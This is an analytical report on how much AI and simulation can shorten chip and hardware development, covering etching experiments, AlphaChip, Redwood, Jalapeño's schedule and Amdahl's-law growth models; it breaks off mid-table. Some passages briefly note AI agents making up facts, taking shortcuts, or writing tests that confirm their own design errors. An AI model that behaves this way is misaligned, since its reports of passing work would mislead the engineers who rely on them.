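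Circuit timing on an established process is one of the best cases for replacing physical tests with simulation. The fab measures its transistors on test chips and tells designers how long each kind of logic gate takes to switch. Software then adds up the delays along every path through the chip. If a signal passes through 20 gates that each take 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), it arrives after 400 picoseconds, within the 500 that a 2-gigahertz clock allows. If the supply voltage dips and every gate slows by 30%, the signal takes 520 picoseconds and arrives late. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on how well engineers estimate the worst dip.

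Simulation works almost as well for optics. Physicists have had the equations for light since the 1860s, and lithography engineers use them to correct the mask, because neighboring shapes blur and distort each other when they print. The correction software needs a different recipe of settings for each process and layer. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an AI agent that edits such a recipe, runs commercial correction software, measures the remaining error and tries again. The agent gets ten tries per case and never needs a wafer. But the test cases come from a free model of a 45-nanometer process, which is much easier than the processes that leading fabs run today.

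Once the light reaches the resist, the result depends on chemistry. The exposure releases acid, which spreads a little before the fab develops the pattern. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a review from July 2026, lists how far the acid spreads among the properties chemists have to fit to the process. It still treats trial and error as a burden in bringing a new resist into production.

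Plasma etching is harder to calculate. The machine turns gases into a mixture of charged and reactive particles that eat into the wafer. Lam Research, which makes etching machines, says on a slide in *Chips Making Chips* (2023) that engineers can't design a process the way they design a chip because of "Too Many Unknowns, Complex Equations to Solve." An exact calculation would need the rate at which each kind of particle reacts with each material, including at the bottom of a hole far too narrow for any instrument.

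Engineers can calculate what a speck of dirt will do to a wire it lands on, but the fab has to count how often specks land, because that depends on the condition of the particular machine. Fabs also make rules from past problems, such as keeping wafers with exposed copper away from equipment that handles bare transistors. Language models break contamination rules and heat limits when they draft sequences of manufacturing steps, according to *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), which proposes filtering their drafts through a program that checks the rules. Such a program can enforce only the rules that the fab has already learned and written down.

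Rare defects are hard to predict for a similar reason. A computer can simulate a million slightly different transistors to find the few that fail, but engineers first have to specify how real transistors vary, and they have measured the extreme cases least.

### Boeing's wings

Aircraft wings show what happens when the physics and the measurements are in place and computing catches up. Air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, and its density and viscosity are easy to measure. Until late in the twentieth century, engineers mainly lacked computers. Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, slides by a chief engineer at Boeing, describes 1980 as a time when engineers "had the equations, not the hardware." (CFD, or computational fluid dynamics, means solving those equations by computer.)

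Ball's slides show that Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, an airliner from around 1980, and 11 for the 787, which it designed in the 2000s. Boeing's announcements from the time give a smaller reduction. Boeing (2003) counted more than 50 wing configurations for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 787, then called the 7E7. Boeing (2004) wrote that it had tested as many as 60 designs in wind tunnels in the past. The true reduction was probably between fourfold and sevenfold. Better software may not explain all of it, since Ball also lists lessons from earlier airplanes among the sources of the 787's design.

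Boeing still planned more than 15,000 hours of wind tunnel testing for the 7E7, enough to keep a single tunnel running day and night for over 20 months. Engineers used the software to discard weak designs early, then tested the promising ones thoroughly. Some of those tests covered takeoff and landing, when the flaps are out. The air then breaks up into eddies of many sizes, and simulating each one would have taken far more computing power than Boeing had. Engineers instead solve simplified equations with approximate terms for the eddies, and someone has to check those terms against measurements. Ball acknowledged that in 2008 they still couldn't solve all the problems they cared about.

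Regulators also wanted to see the real airplane perform. Ball's last slide describes certification in 2008 as "by demonstration" and presents certification by simulation as a hope, with no date. Even with fewer wing tests, the 787 was late. Boeing had planned for it to enter service in 2008, but the first airline received one in 2011. The delay came largely from problems with suppliers and assembly.

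Engineers return to wind tunnels when a wing design is unfamiliar. NASA and Boeing, for example, have run wind-tunnel tests on a scale model whose wings are longer and thinner than those of today's airliners, to work out the problems such wings cause.

### Do computers limit the simulation of new chips?

If Boeing had to wait for better computers, chip companies may have to as well. In 2012, commenters on the online forum LessWrong argued about whether this explains the pace of Moore's law. They were discussing Jed Harris's claim, made about four years earlier, that chip progress speeds up almost in proportion to the computing power available.

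One commenter defended Harris, arguing that each new generation of chips needs long simulations on the current generation, however intelligent the engineers are. A computer from 1980, for example, would take months or years to simulate a processor from 2012. The commenter compared this to software projects in which programmers wait for their code to compile, and thinking faster helps only until they spend all their time waiting.

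A skeptic replied that this couldn't have set the pace. If the simulations had to run as one long chain of calculations, chip progress should have stalled when processors' clock speeds stopped rising. It didn't, so it must be possible to divide the work among many processors. But then Intel could have moved ahead of Moore's law by buying more of them. The skeptic also estimated that if each year of progress needs a month of computing, removing the human work and leaving only simulation would make progress twelve times as fast.

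Harris's defender answered that chip companies had bought just enough computing to stay on schedule. If engineers spend 30% of their time waiting for simulations, shortening the wait isn't worth a fortune.

This answer explains Intel's past behavior, but it also weakens the case for a lasting limit. When thinking takes almost no time, simulation accounts for most of the remaining delay, so spending heavily on it makes sense. An AI company already owns huge numbers of processors it could use for this.

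Adding more machines speeds up some simulation jobs more than others. A thousand emulators can run a thousand different programs on an unfinished chip at once, but each program still has to run in order, its first minute before its second. A physical simulation also has to compute its small time steps in order. Engineers can divide the simulated space among many processors at each step, but this stops helping once the processors spend most of their time exchanging data. Faster chips shorten both kinds of job, unless the next design takes proportionally more work to simulate.

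Neither side addressed measurements that nobody has made. A larger computer would have helped Boeing more than it would help an engineer etching a new material.

### The etching game

Nearly half the steps in making a chip use plasma, and engineers still develop most of these steps by trial and error. One experiment costs more than a thousand dollars, so an engineer typically tests about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, all at Lam Research, turned this work into a game to compare people with algorithms.

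The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. For each recipe, players set 11 controls, including the pressure, two power levels, several gas flows and the temperature of the wafer. A simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements. The hole had to be about 2,500 nanometers deep and 200 wide, with nearly straight sides, and the etch had to be reasonably fast and leave enough of the protective mask. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch for running the machine. Whoever reached the target for the least money won.

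Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually submitted four recipes at a time and almost always changed only one or two controls. All progressed quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000.

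The algorithms used Bayesian optimization. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the outcomes of untested recipes and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It picks a recipe that looks promising, or one whose outcome is uncertain enough to be worth testing, and updates the model with the result. Kanarik and colleagues compared three versions with different statistical models. None included any knowledge of etching, and each began with 32 scattered recipes. In some runs, the best engineer started the search, then gave the algorithm the results so far and a narrower range for the controls. The table shows how often, in 100 runs, each algorithm reached the target for less than $105,000.

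| Statistical model | Algorithm alone | After an early handover from the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-based | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

The researchers stopped most runs once their cost exceeded the engineer's. They let one of the tree-based runs continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

All three algorithms did best when the engineer handed over at the third of five points. With that handover, the Gaussian process version reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, about half the engineer's. Costs were higher when the engineer handed over earlier or later.

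The engineer was valuable early because knowledge of plasma ruled out most possible recipes. A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of meeting the target, compared with 0.27% for one within the engineer's narrower range. The first figure is rough because it implies only about one success in 35,000 samples. Random guessing within the narrower range would have beaten the engineer in an estimated 13% of attempts, slightly more often than the best algorithm did without help. Near the target, the controls affect one another too much for the engineer's method of changing one or two at a time to work well, whereas the algorithms changed many at once. By then, the engineer's further experiments were costing more than their results were worth.

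The cost fell by half, but the time probably fell by less. At four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for 84 recipes in 21 batches. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch. If the engineer had spent $20,000 on four batches before the handover, the algorithm's $32,000 would have paid for 16 more, making 20 in total. The laboratory would have used far fewer wafers but waited for results almost as many times. An algorithm that proposed several recipes per batch could save more time, though perhaps less money.

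### The game was also a simulation

Kanarik and colleagues ran the whole game on a simulator because physical testing would have been too expensive. Three hundred runs at up to $105,000 each could have cost about $31 million, before any handovers. Real wafers and machines also vary, which would have made it hard to compare players. The game had no added variability, according to Lam Research's slides.

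The simulator used known physics where possible and existing measurements for the rest. The team adjusted it until it qualitatively reproduced real etching results. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a 2024 talk by Gottscho, one of the study's authors, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive." The team ran 35,000 random recipes on the simulator just to estimate the odds of success. With an accurate simulator, Lam would have had little need for the game's lesson, because engineers could search for a recipe in the same way and etch a real wafer only to confirm it.

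More computing would improve the simulator somewhat. The team saved time by dividing space into 25-nanometer cells, which are coarse for a hole 200 nanometers wide. Each simulation took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. A grid ten times finer has a thousand times as many cells and needs roughly ten times as many steps, so one simulation could take up to ten weeks on the same cores. A company could afford enough cores to shorten that time, but the simulator would still use the same uncertain reaction rates.

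### After 2023

A newer method appeared to do much better at the same task. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to imitate an etching machine and another to work backward from a desired hole to a recipe. They then corrected the second network using results from the "machine" and reached Kanarik's targets in five iterations. They compare this with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer.

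The comparison is weaker than it looks because Gu and colleagues also worked in simulation, since real trials cost too much. They used artificial data designed to resemble Kanarik's instead of playing the original game. Their count of five iterations excludes the data that trained the imitation machine, and collecting that data on real wafers could be the main expense. The final recipe etches to 2,255.55 nanometers, just above the 2,250 minimum, so a small drift in a real machine could push it out of range. More broadly, *EPreNet*, an April 2026 paper on predicting the shape of an etched hole, notes that most such models cover only a few key parameters.

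Better evidence, from real wafers, exists for another step, laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. No accurate simulator of this cutting exists, and an expert often needs two to four weeks to find good settings for a new product. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose the settings on an industrial machine. It adjusted 11 controls over three passes of the laser, while a technician ran the machine and took the measurements.

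To save wafers, Leeftink and colleagues started with quick inspections under a microscope, which show whether the cut is clean and the chip free of cracks. They began breaking chips to measure their strength only after the algorithm had narrowed its search, testing ten from the front and ten from the back for each setting. On plain silicon, they made this switch after 96 iterations. On production wafers, the algorithm's settings matched the chip strength an expert had achieved and cut wafers 34% faster. An expert then improved the settings further.

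The 34% gain is in production speed and doesn't measure how much sooner a new product would be ready. Laser cutting is also an easier problem than most etching steps. It comes near the end of manufacturing, and the technician can see most faults right away instead of many layers later.

### Fewer experiments or faster ones

Chemists and materials scientists have gone further and built self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that measured the benefit. Their main figure is the acceleration factor:

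acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needs / experiments the algorithm needs

The median was 6, and the values ranged from 1.3 to 100. Adesiji and colleagues conclude that the laboratories get results "six times faster than random sampling," but the factor is based on the number of experiments, not the number of days.

Most of the comparisons were with random choices or a regular grid, which few engineers would use. The factor of 100 came from a simulated search through a model built from earlier data. Only seven of the 33 factors in the review came from new physical experiments. Those seven ranged from 2.5 to 56, and none came from a comparison with a human expert. The factor of 1.3 came from a comparison with human experts, who needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while the algorithm needed ten. That problem had only one setting to adjust,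 and the benefit tends to grow with the number of settings.

In a harder contest, an algorithm competed with 50 expert chemists to improve a reaction, using results from experiments that others had already run. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The etching game followed the same pattern, with people ahead at the start and algorithms ahead at the end.

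Even an imperfect simulation can cut the number of physical tests. In one study in the review, researchers used an algorithm to search for the toughest shape of a small printed structure. The algorithm needed only a tenth as many physical tests when it started with results from a mechanical simulation. The simulation only had to point to promising shapes, because the tests could correct its errors.

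In simulated searches, Adesiji and colleagues also found that random noise can sharply increase the number of experiments an algorithm needs, especially when the best settings lie in a narrow range. The etching game had very little noise compared with a fab, so the savings in a fab could be smaller.

If a team needs 60 random experiments to find a good recipe, an algorithm with the median factor of 6 needs 10. The time saved depends on how many experiments run at once and how long each round takes.

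| How the team chooses experiments | Experiments | Rounds | One-day rounds | 90-day rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, one at a time | 60 | 60 | 2 months | 15 years |
| At random, all at once | 60 | 1 | 1 day | 3 months |
| By algorithm, one at a time | 10 | 10 | 10 days | 2½ years |
| By algorithm, five at a time | 15 | 3 | 3 days | 9 months |

(The last row assumes that the algorithm needs 15 experiments instead of 10 because it chooses five before seeing any of their results.)

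If each round takes 90 days, choosing experiments one at a time takes ten times as long as running all 60 together, although it uses a sixth as many wafers. A company that cares more about time than money should run large batches and use AI to choose the experiments well. Robots that complete a round in half the time would halve every figure in the last two columns. They could do that for many chemistry experiments, but would save much less time in a fab, which already moves wafers automatically.

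Engineers can often measure the result of a single etching step within a day, so an algorithm that learns from one recipe at a time can be useful. If a fault appears only on a finished wafer, each result takes longer, and they may do better to start with dozens of variants at once, even if most are wasted.

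## How much has AI shortened chip design?

Until tape-out, a chip is only a file, so AI can work on it without waiting for a fab. OpenAI took its Jalapeño chip from first code to tape-out in nine months, about half the usual time, and one startup talks about designing a chip in a week. Nearly all such figures come from the companies that built the systems. The figures cover different parts of the work, and some of the designs have never been manufactured.

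### AlphaChip

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google claimed that AI could do months of layout work in under six hours. Their paper in *Nature*, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describes the system Google later named AlphaChip. It handles floorplanning, the part of layout in which engineers decide where the largest components go.

Engineers split a large chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain millions of logic gates and hundreds of macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories. Placing two macros that exchange a lot of data far apart makes their signals arrive late and wastes power in the long wires, but placing them too close together leaves no room for the wires.

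AlphaChip treats floorplanning as a game. It lays a grid over the block and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. A neural network chooses the square for each macro, using a map of which components connect to which. Once all the macros are down, an older method that treats wires like springs pulls groups of logic gates into the remaining space. AlphaChip then scores the result:

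score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires must run through the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The constants λ and γ set how much each counts toward the score. The score is only a quick estimate, because running the full design software after every attempt would take too long. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then adjusts the network so that it makes high-scoring choices more often. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network on earlier blocks so that it would not have to learn each new one from scratch.

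Google researchers reported that AlphaChip's layouts matched or beat those of the company's engineers in power, speed and area. They compared layouts for blocks from Google's own AI chips, the TPUs. Those designs are trade secrets, so nobody outside Google could repeat the comparison.

A second group at Google compared the method with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with any arrangement and changes it at random. It keeps every improvement, and to avoid getting stuck early, it also accepts some changes for the worse, but less often as it goes on. In a 2022 draft that Google declined to publish, the group concluded that simulated annealing produced better layouts.

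Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reached a similar conclusion in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs, where simulated annealing and human experts generally did better. Kahng had written a favorable commentary for *Nature* when the original paper came out, and he retracted the commentary in September 2023. *Nature* investigated the original paper, left it in place, and published an addendum with more detail in 2024.

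Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They wrote that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. They also objected that the public designs were for older manufacturing processes. The first objection is serious, because learning from earlier blocks was the main idea of the *Nature* paper. Outsiders still can't test AlphaChip on the TPU blocks Google built it for.

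The dispute is about which method gives the better layout. Both sides agree that a computer can floorplan a block quickly, since simulated annealing also finishes in hours. Neither side has shown how much sooner any chip taped out. Cutting floorplanning from months to hours shortens the schedule by months only if all other work is waiting for the floorplan, but engineers usually keep changing the logic during layout.

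Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Tom's Hardware reports that by 2024 the company had used AlphaChip for three generations of TPUs. Working TPUs show that the layouts are usable, but not whether another method would have done as well.

### Ricursive's week

Goldie and Mirhoseini now want to automate the rest of chip design. Their startup, Ricursive Intelligence (2025), promised in its launch announcement to develop "superior hardware in a fraction of the time," but did not specify how much time it expected to save.

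Goldie was more specific at a technology conference in October 2026. She said a company that needs six months, a year or two years to design a chip has to be very selective, but one that could do it in a week could make custom chips for all kinds of uses. The news site Infobae's report on her talk mentions no chip that Ricursive has designed in a week. The company gave no production dates and announced no new contracts with manufacturers, so designing a chip in a week is still a goal.

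Ricursive says its system lays out a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. Doing so could find arrangements that engineers working block by block would miss. The founders mention wavy patterns, and recall that AlphaChip once surprised engineers with a doughnut-shaped arrangement that worked better. They have promised more details.

Infobae describes AlphaChip as generating chip designs in hours instead of the months or years human teams need, but the six-hour claim in the *Nature* paper covers only floorplans, not the rest of the design.

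Goldie's argument about efficiency may be stronger. She expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years and says chips will have to make better use of wafers, fabs and data centers. Because lithography machines are in short supply, a design that gets more computing from each wafer would be valuable even if it took just as long to make.

### Redwood, from specification to FPGA

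Architect Labs claims to have automated most of the design work before layout. Its AI took the Redwood processor from two architects' specification to an FPGA in under two weeks. For some parts of the chip, the AI generated several alternatives with different control logic and data paths, then compared their area and timing. According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, a revised version is running on the FPGA less than 48 hours after the architects change the specification.

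The 48 hours include rewriting and rechecking the design. The physical change is trivial because an FPGA only has to load a new file, whereas a manufactured chip would have to go through the fab again.

The company also says that the first version to leave simulation showed no errors when it ran on the FPGA, and that its tests reached 95% code coverage and 95% functional coverage on every block. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests exercised. Functional coverage is the share of situations on a checklist, such as two requests arriving at once, that the tests produced. A situation missing from the checklist could go untested without lowering either figure.

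This matters more when the same AI system writes both the design and the tests, which *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, by Peddie, says happened here. If the AI misreads the specification, it may build the mistake into the chip and then write a test that expects it. Human teams reduce this risk by having different people write the design and the tests, and an AI company could use separate models. Architect Labs would have a stronger case if it let an outside team write its own tests from the same specification.

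The performance figures combine measurements with a forecast. They show how fast each device runs Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, in tokens (word fragments) per second.

| Device | Clock speed | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Nano on an FPGA, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 | not given |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W |
| Redwood made on Samsung's 8-nanometer process, forecast | not given | 49 | 1.335 W |

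The working version is therefore less than half as fast as Nvidia's product. The forecast is close to what one gets by speeding up the FPGA version to Nvidia's clock speed:

12.1 × 1,020 / 250 ≈ 49

Output can rise in step with the clock only if memory supplies data fast enough, because a model's parameters must be read again for every token. If each of the 0.6 billion parameters takes one byte, 49 tokens a second requires about 29 gigabytes a second. Ordinary memory chips can supply that, so the speed is plausible. The power forecast is harder to check because an FPGA uses much more power than a dedicated chip with the same logic.

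By autumn 2026, Architect Labs had not announced that Redwood had been manufactured. According to iXBT, the next steps are layout and preparation for production, and the company is working on a version for a TSMC process. If the company never makes the Samsung version, nobody will be able to test the forecast directly.

Even if Redwood took two weeks to design, it will have to compete with whatever is on sale when its first chips leave the fab, and Nvidia's product will have changed by then. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that Nvidia announced a successor that same week, due in the first half of 2027. Nvidia promises twice the performance of the Jetson Orin Nano Super, itself a faster version of the module in the table.

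Architect Labs also ran Qwen3 on Redwood and used the model to find several improvements to Redwood's own software and timing. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, but the model was tuning small parts of an existing design and worked within the company's larger AI system.

### Testing the agents

Other developers have built AI agents that carry a design through many steps. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), by Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia, is useful evidence because it tested leading models that Nvidia had not made. Experienced hardware engineers created its 783 problems, which involve writing, fixing and checking Verilog, the language many engineers use for RTL code. No model solved more than 34% of the code-writing problems on its first try, and agents had particular trouble with verification and with reusing existing code.

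Those scores are now old, and models have become much better at programming since mid-2025. An agent that can run tests and correct its mistakes should also do better than a model with one attempt. The scores are still a useful warning that a model can be good at ordinary software and much worse at hardware, where many operations happen at once and each signal has to arrive on time.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper by the company Verkor, reports that an agent built an AI accelerator called VerTQ in 80 hours. VerTQ runs TurboQuant, a method of compressing the intermediate results that a language model stores while it writes an answer. The agent chose the architecture, wrote and verified the logic, improved the timing and put the design on an FPGA. An earlier version of the agent had built only a fairly simple processor. Verkor had found that this version was weak at reasoning about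 architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification.

According to the paper, a normal chip takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of people and more than $400 million. Eighty hours is about 1/160 of 18 months, but the two figures cover different work. VerTQ speeds up one algorithm, and the agent took the design only as far as an FPGA. The normal schedule covers a complete chip, including layout, power and packaging.

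*A3D* (2026) describes a similar system that gives each step of accelerator design to a separate specialist agent. Its designers chose this structure partly because language models make up facts, take shortcuts and lose track of long tasks. The structure can stop such faults from spreading only if a check catches them before the next agent builds on the result.

Mathematical proof is one way to catch design errors. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directed a group of AI agents to design a small computing system and prove properties of every layer, from the application down to the hardware. An independent program checks each step of a proof, so an AI can't get a false proof accepted by sounding convincing. The project began with empty code repositories on July 6, 2026, and reached tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The paper compares this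 with earlier verified systems such as seL4, an operating system core, which took expert teams years.

But a proof covers only the property it states, and an AI may prove the wrong one. A proof about logic gates also doesn't rule out a failure caused by a dip in the supply voltage. The design went onto a shared manufacturing run, in which many small projects split the cost of one set of masks, but the paper doesn't report tests on a returned chip. The paper does show that one person with consumer AI products can now reach tape-out on a small design, though nobody has shown the same for a chip the size of Jalapeño.

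### Jalapeño's nine months

Jalapeño is the best evidence so far because OpenAI has manufactured it. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports nine months from the first RTL code to manufacturing, and less than 20 months from an initial architecture to the first chip. The tape-out was in November 2025 and the first chips came back from the fab in May 2026, so the first RTL code dates from around February 2025 and work on the architecture began no earlier than about autumn 2024.

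(One date doesn't fit. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has spoken of starting "that work" in November 2025. He can't have meant the chip's design, because nine months from then would end after the first chips had arrived.)

Ho says the same work used to take 18 months to two years. In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, he calls the nine months a "new baseline" for a very talented team with AI, but does not promise that every chip will take as little time. If his comparison is fair, OpenAI saved nine to 15 months.

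AI explains only part of Jalapeño's short design time. OpenAI avoided some difficult technologies, such as stacked computing chips and optical connections inside the package. Broadcom did much of the layout and, as Tom's Hardware points out, reuses a lot of its own logic across customers' chips. OpenAI also had plenty of money and knew exactly which software the chip had to run. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so AI's effect can't be separated from these other causes. OpenAI says only that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process."

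Cadence and Synopsys announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had finished hundreds of designs with their AI tools, which mostly tune the layout and other well-defined steps. Ho's usual schedule of 18 to 24 months may therefore already include some help from AI. If so, the nine months would reflect what newer models and everything else at OpenAI added.

Where OpenAI used its models is clearer than how much time they saved. The engineers wrote parts of the chip with XLS, a free Google tool that turns something close to ordinary program code into Verilog hardware code. XLS suited the language models well because they had been trained on far more ordinary code than hardware code. Engineers used the models to analyze, change or write parts of the design, then checked the results. The team averaged fewer than 100 people, although this count presumably leaves out Broadcom's engineers.

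The models also made some circuits smaller. In 2025, Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quoted OpenAI's president describing "massive area reductions" and improvements that would have taken human designers weeks to find. OpenAI later reported area reductions of 10% for the matrix units, which do most of an AI model's arithmetic, and 8% for another kind of arithmetic unit. Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI did not clarify the voltage and temperature conditions behind the comparison. These savings improve the chip, but a team that wanted only to finish early could have skipped them.

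OpenAI used the standard commercial software for the last checks before tape-out, such as whether every signal arrives on time. Ho said there is "no real alternative today." An AI can run this software and fix the problems it finds, but each run still takes computing time.

OpenAI's models were also useful after the chips arrived. When engineers first ran one part of a language model on Jalapeño, it ran at 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit. About 40 hours later, after AI had reworked the software, it reached 88.94%. The 287-fold gain means little because the starting point was so low, but getting close to the limit in two days is impressive if the figure holds up. Such fast tuning would shorten bring-up, but not the reliability tests that run at the same time.

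The manufactured chip confirms that the design works. OpenAI said in June that samples were running at their intended speed and power. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The revised version is so much more efficient that Tom's Hardware suggests the team may have overlooked something in the first one. If so, part of the time saved before tape-out went into a second round of manufacturing.

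The next chip could be quicker to design, because OpenAI started the project with models such as o3 and ended it with much stronger internal ones, including some trained for chip design. According to Infobae, early versions of GPT-6 Astra could write Verilog directly and came close to running some design tools on their own. But Ho doubts that OpenAI will keep taping out new chips at this pace. He said the underlying technology would not advance enough between chips, and that a 2% improvement would not justify replacing a fleet of machines.

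### How much of the schedule is design?

The table divides Jalapeño's development into stages, from the first hiring to the planned start of deployment. The dates are approximate, and the last row is based on OpenAI's plan.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, specification and architecture | July 2024 – February 2025 | 7 | 24% |
| RTL code, verification and layout | February – November 2025 | 9 | 31% |
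| Masks, wafers and packaging | November 2025 – May 2026 | 6 | 21% |
| Bring-up, qualification and first deployment | May – December 2026 | 7 | 24% |

Everything before tape-out took 16 of the 29 months, or 55%. The nine months that OpenAI advertises took 31%.

If that stage had lasted Ho's 18 to 24 months and nothing else had changed, the whole project would have taken 38 to 44 months, and the stage would have taken up about half of that time. OpenAI's project took 29 months, which is 24–34% less. HotHardware's estimate of two to three years from concept to tape-out would put the project at 37 to 49 months and the saving at 22–41%. On either estimate, halving the design time got OpenAI to its first deployment well under twice as fast, even if AI accounts for the whole saving.

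The share also depends on when the schedule is considered to end. Extending it to the end of 2027, when most of Jalapeño's output is due, adds about a year. Everything before tape-out then falls to 39% of the schedule, and the nine months fall to 22%.

Design takes up an even smaller share when a chip needs a new process, because designers can do much of their work while the fab is still developing that process. If the design is already finished when the process is ready, designing the chip nine months faster doesn't make the first one arrive sooner. But the designers could start nine months later and work from more accurate measurements of the new transistors.

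## If design took no time, how fast could hardware improve?

Suppose a new generation of hardware takes 36 months, and engineers spend 18 of them thinking and 18 waiting for wafers, prototypes and tests. (These are round numbers for illustration, but OpenAI's Jalapeño chip had a similar split, with 55% of its schedule before tape-out.) If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the generation takes

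18/10 + 18 = 19.8 months

Even if design took no time, a hardware generation would still take 18 months. Making design ten times faster would save 16.2 months, and any further speed-up could save at most another 1.8.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Extra processors shorten only the parts of a program that can use them, so the other parts soon take up most of the running time. For hardware, let *p* be the share of the schedule that engineers spend thinking, and suppose thinking becomes *s* times as fast. The whole schedule then speeds up by

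speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, this approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of schedule spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as fast | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The first row comes from aviation. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what delays new airliners. The rest includes building prototypes, running thousands of hours of physical tests, convincing regulators and setting up production lines. He concludes that a tenfold speed-up is impossible. His conclusion holds for any share below 90%, so it doesn't depend on the exact guess.

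Under Amdahl's law, slower thinking can delay a project greatly even where faster thinking speeds it up only modestly. In the 36-month example, engineers who think ten times more slowly need 180 + 18 = 198 months, or 5.5 times as long, while engineers who think ten times faster finish only 1.8 times as fast. A contributor to *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI research, makes the same point: "a chain can’t be as strong as its strongest link." This asymmetry undermines an argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which describes an imaginary AI company with fewer researchers and less time than today's, but the same total computing power. *Slow corporations* argues that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect an army of very fast AI researchers to make correspondingly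 more.

### A delay in every generation

Amdahl's law describes a single generation of chips, but in an intelligence explosion each generation speeds up the thinking behind the next. In Yudkowsky's example, doublings of computing speed take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

If each generation also needs six months of physical work, the first takes 24 months, the second 15 and the third 10.5. Ten generations take about 36 months of thinking and 60 months of physical work, or about 96 months in total. By then, thinking takes only about a day per generation, and the physical work still takes six months. Computing speed therefore doubles about every six months from then on, which is steady exponential growth.

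A fixed delay therefore prevents the blow-up but still allows very fast progress. Over ten years, computers would become 32 times as fast at the starting pace of one doubling every 24 months, and about a million times as fast at one doubling every six months.

Yudkowsky compares the time needed to build new sensors and manipulators to a delay in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction would have died out without them. The neutron level doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay made growth about 1,200 times slower, but growth was still exponential.

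The result changes again if the delay itself shrinks. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this argument about the months it takes to train a new AI model. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the runs could approach zero length. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

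Applied to the six-month delay, suppose each generation cuts it by a fifth:

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

All the thinking and physical work now add up to 66 months, so the blow-up returns. It disappears again if the delay can't fall below some minimum, which is two months in the table.

| Physical delay per generation | Tenth generation takes | First ten take | First twenty take | In the long run |
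|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 36 months | 36 months | Infinite speed after 36 months |
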